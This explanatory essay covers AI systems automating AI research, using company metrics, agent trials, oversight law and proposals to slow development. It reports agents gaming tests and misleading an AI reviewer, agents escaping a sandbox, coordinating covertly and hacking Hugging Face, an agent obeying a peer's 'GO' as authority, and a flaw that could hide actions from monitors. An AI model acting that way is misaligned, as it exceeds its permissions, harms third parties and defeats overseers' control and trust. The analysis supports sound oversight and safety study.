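OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says that, for now, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

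OpenAI's data fit this description. The company sorted its coding agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. That share is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence.

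Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a brief clarification or a rescue, so this figure doesn't show how much of the work people did. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

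By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic uses a different measure, an index published in September 2026 on which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so "leads" is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may misjudge what counts as leading in the same ways Claude does. If the ratings were equally lenient in both months, the rise would be more trustworthy than the 26% figure. The two companies' measures can't be converted into each other,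 because OpenAI's "intern" is a type of system and Anthropic's index is a share of work.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the test used sessions from just before a human researcher took a wrong turn. The Mythos Preview model chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Another researcher might also have chosen better at those points, so the improvement between models is more informative than either model's score against the researcher.

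Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Agents that had to answer an open question

None of these measures shows whether an agent could run a whole project. AI-written papers have passed peer review, but a developer can submit many and report only the ones that were accepted. Reviewers also disagree a lot. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

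Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a stricter test. They gave an AI agent the research question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the findings. The original authors, who had already spent months on the questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and paid computing time for experiments.

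The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the trial, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People intervened only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

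Yet the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses had resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent found that a few signals didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The epidemiologist's agent would make the same mistake if it compared her city with three towns, saw no difference and reported that diesel bans don't affect asthma.

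More time or money probably wouldn't have helped, because the agents didn't use what they had. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers also pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have redesigned the study.

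The trial covered only two papers. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave a human team the same six days, so the trial doesn't show that people would have done better at that speed. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

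### Agents that had a score to improve

Agents did far better when they could measure their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with "automated alignment researchers", agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The agents had to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

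Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on larger models and, in nearly every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the faults didn't disappear. In two later runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

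For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise the idea after seeing a score, whereas the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if every method were equally good and scores varied only by luck, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only about one for the best of four human ideas. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct.

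The large number of attempts is also an advantage because each attempt is cheap. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130 in AI usage, plus the cost of the chips that trained the models. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. This is some evidence that people don't have to design the study. But people had already chosen the ten faults, selected the tests and written the rules, so they still controlled the question and what counted as an answer. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

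A monitoring system found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their methods. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have got further.

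In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was working directly to raise this audit score, and Anthropic's training had to cover much more.

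| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | People | People |
| What guided the agents | AI reviews of their drafts | Scores on several tests |
| Attempts | One paper per question | About 150 scored methods per fault |
| Who or what judged the result | The authors of the original papers | Tests and automated audits |
| Result | Both papers rejected | All ten faults reduced |

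### Why a mechanical check makes delegation easier

Both trials mainly used the same AI model, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Suppose an agent makes 150 attempts at a problem, each with a 2% chance of being right. It has about a 95% chance of producing at least one right answer. If software can recognise a right answer, one is enough, and the 147 or so failures use only computing time.

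Without such a check, a person has to pick out the three or so right answers. If she accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, she ends up with about 17, of which only two or three are right. More attempts would give her more right answers, but also more wrong ones and more to read. Attempts that take little effort are therefore most valuable when checking them is also easy and accurate.

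Mathematics is the clearest case, because software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A reader can then trust the proof without trusting the model that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. But the software confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a mathematician still has to decide whether that is the statement she cares about and whether it is interesting.

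In other fields, a mechanical check usually covers only part of what matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. The results of the epidemiologist's overnight study could be reproduced perfectly even though the study included the town with the closed children's ward.

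A mechanical check also can't settle who led the research. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory can test whether an enzyme works, but how much credit Claude deserves depends on what it added to what the group already knew.

### Whether AI research by AI sustains itself

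An AI that improves AI research could help build a better AI, which could improve the research further. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion of intelligence once machines could design better machines than people could. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the explosion might not happen even if AI takes over all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

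They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing power. In their main calculation, this requires

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that algorithms that make computing power 2.7 times as effective raise this score by about 6.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

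Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points multiplies productivity by about four.

At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms would lead to a smaller one. A 2.7-fold improvement would raise research effort about 1.75-fold, which would eventually produce a further improvement of about 1.75-fold. The next would be about 1.4-fold. At the threshold, each improvement would be as large as the one before.

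Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering speeds up research by a smaller amount because experiments also need computing power. Both points suggest that the true gain is below 9%. But the threshold is just as uncertain. They cite another estimate, by Ho, that all algorithmic improvements together make computing power ten times as effective each year. If that is right and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet sustaining itself. The researchers also expect the gain per point to keep rising as AI becomes more useful.

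An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If two parts of training a model use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost none, training becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other part still needs as much as before. Amdahl's law limits how far tireless machines can speed up a job for the same reason. Agents will probably speed up easily checked tasks first. Algorithms, software and mathematics might then advance quickly, while AI improves slowly at work that depends on judgement or on new data from the real world.

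Computing power may be the tightest limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If new ideas need large experiments, a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Companies could use higher revenue to buy more chips, which is a second way for AI to speed up its own progress, but the 15% threshold doesn't include it.

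Research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility. People could still choose every question and approve every result, but with much less time for each.

### Whether to entrust alignment research to AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for automating this research mainly because it will have to keep up if AI speeds up its own development. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and working out how to build a superintelligent AI safely may take a huge amount of work. He suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it could then help with the remaining work of making superintelligence safe.

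Carlsmith doesn't think this requires people to withdraw. They could assess the research while AI produces it and intervene only when they see a problem, which would put them on the loop.

He expects some research to be much easier to hand over than the rest, and he distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A clear measure improves | Raising a model's score on a test |
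| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and proofs | Finding out what a part of a model does |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Judging whether a safety argument would hold for a superintelligent AI |

Research on making AI more capable often belongs to the first kind. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI could therefore do a lot of it and help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

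People can evaluate an AI's research in two ways. They can examine the work itself, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Carlsmith isn't sure how far this can go, and he doubts that such help would let ordinary online workers assess new string theory research. Or they can study the AI that produced the work, for example by testing it on problems with known answers, and infer how far to trust it on other problems. This second method fails if the AI is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues a goal of its own, because it might do honest work only where people could check. A scheming AI might also hold back good ideas.

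*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming. Before a company releases a new model, someone has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. Nobody can measure this directly, because doing so would mean giving a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much it reveals.

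Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each of which has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they all miss the model when it is wrong, the chance is at least one in 20. Research by many copies of one AI is especially likely to contain shared mistakes like this.

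People make such mistakes as well, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI's would be harder to catch. Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. And it can produce far more research than anyone can read. A scientist who signed a safety assessment based on thousands of AI studies would have formal authority over the decision, but the AI would have most of the real authority.

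Scientists usually correct mistakes when later experiments contradict them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. A reply to the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly suggests that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because its success eventually shows up in things like revenue and people can usually recover from a failure and try again.

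The trials support parts of both arguments. Chen and colleagues showed that agents can reduce known faults when tests define success, as Carlsmith would expect. But they chose these faults partly because good tests already existed, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating work that is hard to supervise. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues drew sweeping conclusions from a few weak experiments, which would be a serious mistake in a safety assessment. Experts caught it easily, but mistakes that experts wouldn't notice are more worrying, and neither trial could measure how often agents make them.

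The case for letting AI systems lead is therefore strongest in alignment research where several independent tests can expose a bad result. People have better reason to keep judging what the tests prove, although that won't make their judgement reliable.

The companies doing this research are uncertain too. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement while keeping AI aligned. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic is "least certain" whether anyone could solve the alignment problem if AI improved itself without people.

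Carlsmith also thinks limits on AI development remain extremely important, because even excellent automated researchers need time to do the work. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, partly because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If so, a company that let AI lead all the research it already could would probably speed up capabilities more than alignment.

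## Losing control that was handed over, and rules meant to keep it

A company that lets AI lead its research usually expects to be able to take the work back. It can lose that ability suddenly, when agents do things nobody authorised. Society could lose it over many years, by relying on AI for so much that taking the work back is no longer practical. OpenAI suffered a sudden loss in July 2026, and the victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

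### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer and had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face or OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

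The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked on it.

Most of them already had the right answer, also by cheating. But they had read public documents about the test and expected the scoring software to check how they had found the answer, so they spent days trying to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so attacking Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

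METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part. Another had similar doubts and paused, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust instructions like this.

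### Whether a person in the loop would have stopped it

Having people approve every step would have been impractical. If 1,200 agents had each asked for approval once an hour for a week, they would have made about 200,000 requests. At a minute each, reviewing them would have taken 84 people working full time that week, and tired reviewers approve most of what they see.

Having a person review only requests for internet access would have taken far less work. Such requests should have been rare because the test was meant to run offline, and the reviewer could have refused nearly all of them. But the agents got online without asking anyone. Human review is useful only if agents can't bypass it, so it still depends on technical barriers.

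OpenAI's staff were on the loop, since they could stop the tests at any time. They also had several warnings, according to OpenAI and Axios.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
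| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents | The security team repaired the system and tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff therefore had the authority to intervene but didn't understand what they were seeing. A rule that a human must be able to stop the system wouldn't have helped, because the staff could already stop it.

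OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone finds it convincing, and nobody was convinced by the one on 27 June.

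OpenAI has since changed how it handles the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the activity continued unless they had a reason to stop it. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself, which would delegate the decision to stop as well. Automatic shutdown seems sensible for a test, because an unnecessary one wastes only some computing time, but it would be a worse idea for an agent running a hospital's systems.

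### Pauses in training and release

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, one of its research models gained limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

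During this pause, OpenAI had agents attack its own defences, and they found ways to escape, which OpenAI says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the faults in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. July's attack was far from the only incident, as OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

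Anthropic's pause was still under way in early December. The company has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if security and safety haven't improved enough by January (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Smaller research projects are continuing, so the delay should set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule. Many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

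### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any agent breaking a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

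Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, in proportion to the country's output, and its citizens demand schools that would cost $10 billion a year. If people do all the work and half of them strike, the government loses tax at a rate of $50 billion a year, so it has good reason to pay for the schools. If AI does 90% of the work, the same strike costs it only $5 billion a year, and it can afford to wait. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' consent.

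Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, politics and culture to weaken one another's safeguards, even if citizens can still vote the government out. Voters can normally restrain companies, but companies that run on AI could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI systems might produce most of what voters read. Each decision to hand work to AI could look reasonable to whoever makes it. For example, if the epidemiologist's department let an agent publish its estimates, and the city let another agent set traffic rules based on them, both would save money. But a driver who objected to a rule might find that nobody at either place could explain it.

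One objection is that people with reliable AI advisers would see this coming and organise against it, but good advice might not be enough. An insurer can learn from its adviser that the whole industry would be better off keeping its checks, and still lose customers if it is the only one that keeps them.

Another objection is that institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Norway also stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when the money no longer comes from citizens' work. These are serious arguments against the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needed its people to run the country. No society has yet had to support nearly everyone out of goodwill or legal obligation alone.

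The theory is also hard to test, because its early stages look like ordinary automation. One indicator is where governments get their money. Most US federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls. A large shift towards taxing AI companies would be consistent with what Kulveit and colleagues predict, but it wouldn't prove that the government had stopped listening to voters.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

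Researchers at Hugging Face warned about autonomous agents more than a year before the attack on their company. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much control they take from people. The lowest level is a model whose output doesn't affect what a program does next, and the highest is a fully autonomous agent, which can write and run new code without limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and they see no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset them. They therefore want developers to build only agents that leave some control with people.

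Their claim about benefits looks weaker after a year in which agents translated half a million lines of Bun's code in 11 days, though those agents worked within limits and a person watched them. OpenAI's agents also had limits but got past them, so an agent can move up the scale without its developer intending it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for human control by citing a 1980 incident in which American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Officers checked the warning against other sensors and found that it was a false alarm.

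Human control can also be dangerous when it is done badly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, who was fully in the loop, gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

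The officers in 1980 had independent evidence and used it. The Vincennes crew had a few minutes, were already fighting Iranian boats, and misread their own instruments. Human control is worth much more in the first situation than in the second, so a rule that only requires a person to make the decision omits important conditions, such as enough time and independent evidence.

### Oversight as a legal duty

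The best-known law on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
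- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an overseer can be on the loop, monitoring the system and intervening when needed. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

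Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), so there is no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies nevertheless reassure the public and let governments adopt flawed systems on the grounds that somebody is checking. Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify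 using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

Article 14 is open to some of this criticism, because people can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. But the law also says that oversight must be effective. A regulator could take this to mean that a bank has to plant errors in its system's output and measure how many its staff catch. That would answer much of Green's objection, whereas a regulator who accepted a training certificate and a stop button would prove him right. The stop button is still useful to a person who learns about a fault she would never have spotted herself.

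A person assigned to oversee an automated system can also take the blame when it fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

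This is close to what Madeleine Clare Elish means by a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed that job, and it consisted of waiting for a rare event, which people do badly. Punishing only the overseer gives a company little reason to improve the job.

### Weapons and the speed of decisions

The AI Act exempts military systems, although keeping a person in control is hardest with weapons. If a missile flying just above the sea at a kilometre a second appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 25 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. If a person takes ten seconds to approve the shot, little time is left for a second attempt. Warships have therefore carried defensive guns for decades that can fire automatically, with the crew on the loop.

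This is a strong argument for automatic missile defence but a much weaker one for automatic attacks on people, where commanders often have hours or days to choose a target, though they may not use that time. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system before approving a strike, often checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, the officers were formally in the loop but had little real control.

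The need for speed can also lead militaries to automate attack, not just defence. If one side's drones choose targets in a second, an opponent who waits for human approval may lose its own drones first. Both sides are therefore under the same pressure as the insurers to drop human approval.

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who should set the limits on how the government used Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for foreign threats. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals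 court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than this suggests. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said current AI wasn't reliable enough for them. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already govern weapons, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. It has a point, since voters can't remove the head of a software company. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often its product fails, and people don't usually expect a manufacturer to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

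Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order, although it said its terms, too, required human responsibility for the use of force.

### Slowing everyone down

A company that slows down alone can lose its place to a rival, so many people in the industry want rules that slow everyone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

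In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He warned that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that these governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

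He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

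On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they would require companies to assess risks before training a model, admit embedded evaluators and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, which Amodei presents as a way to keep humans in the loop of AI development.

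Suppose a company takes six months to develop each model and must wait before using it to help develop the next. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight and a half months. If AI cut development to one month, the same wait would more than triple the cycle, to three and a half months. The rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest. But a company could make each new model a bigger advance and keep using older models during the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own. That would lengthen a six-month cycle by only about 8%.

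#### Objections to pacing

The most common objection is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the true gap might hardly change. This reasoning applies best to delays in release. Amodei's waiting period would instead limit the use of AI for AI research, which would reduce the American lead, though according to ChinaTalk it probably would not eliminate it. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

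Agreements between rivals to slow down create a legal problem. If car makers agreed to bring out new models more slowly, competition authorities would probably treat them as a cartel. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that some American specialists have the same worry about AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". If Congress set the pace, it would largely avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't be making the agreement.

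But a law might also protect the biggest companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large labs can afford audits and evaluators more easily than start-ups can. Congress could exempt small models, but safety advocates worry about some of those too, because anyone can download and alter them.

Others think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of it but expects companies to find ways around risk reports and tests unless the law gives these requirements real force. He also says the labs haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because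 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be built safely.

#### Where the proposals stand

By early December 2026 the industry's support had grown, but Congress hadn't passed any of this. OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. AI companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Ya Libnan found "no new laws, no real enforcement" 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. His second met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress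 to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Each company still decides for itself when to slow down and when to start again, though the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and some Democrats are calling for new restrictions.
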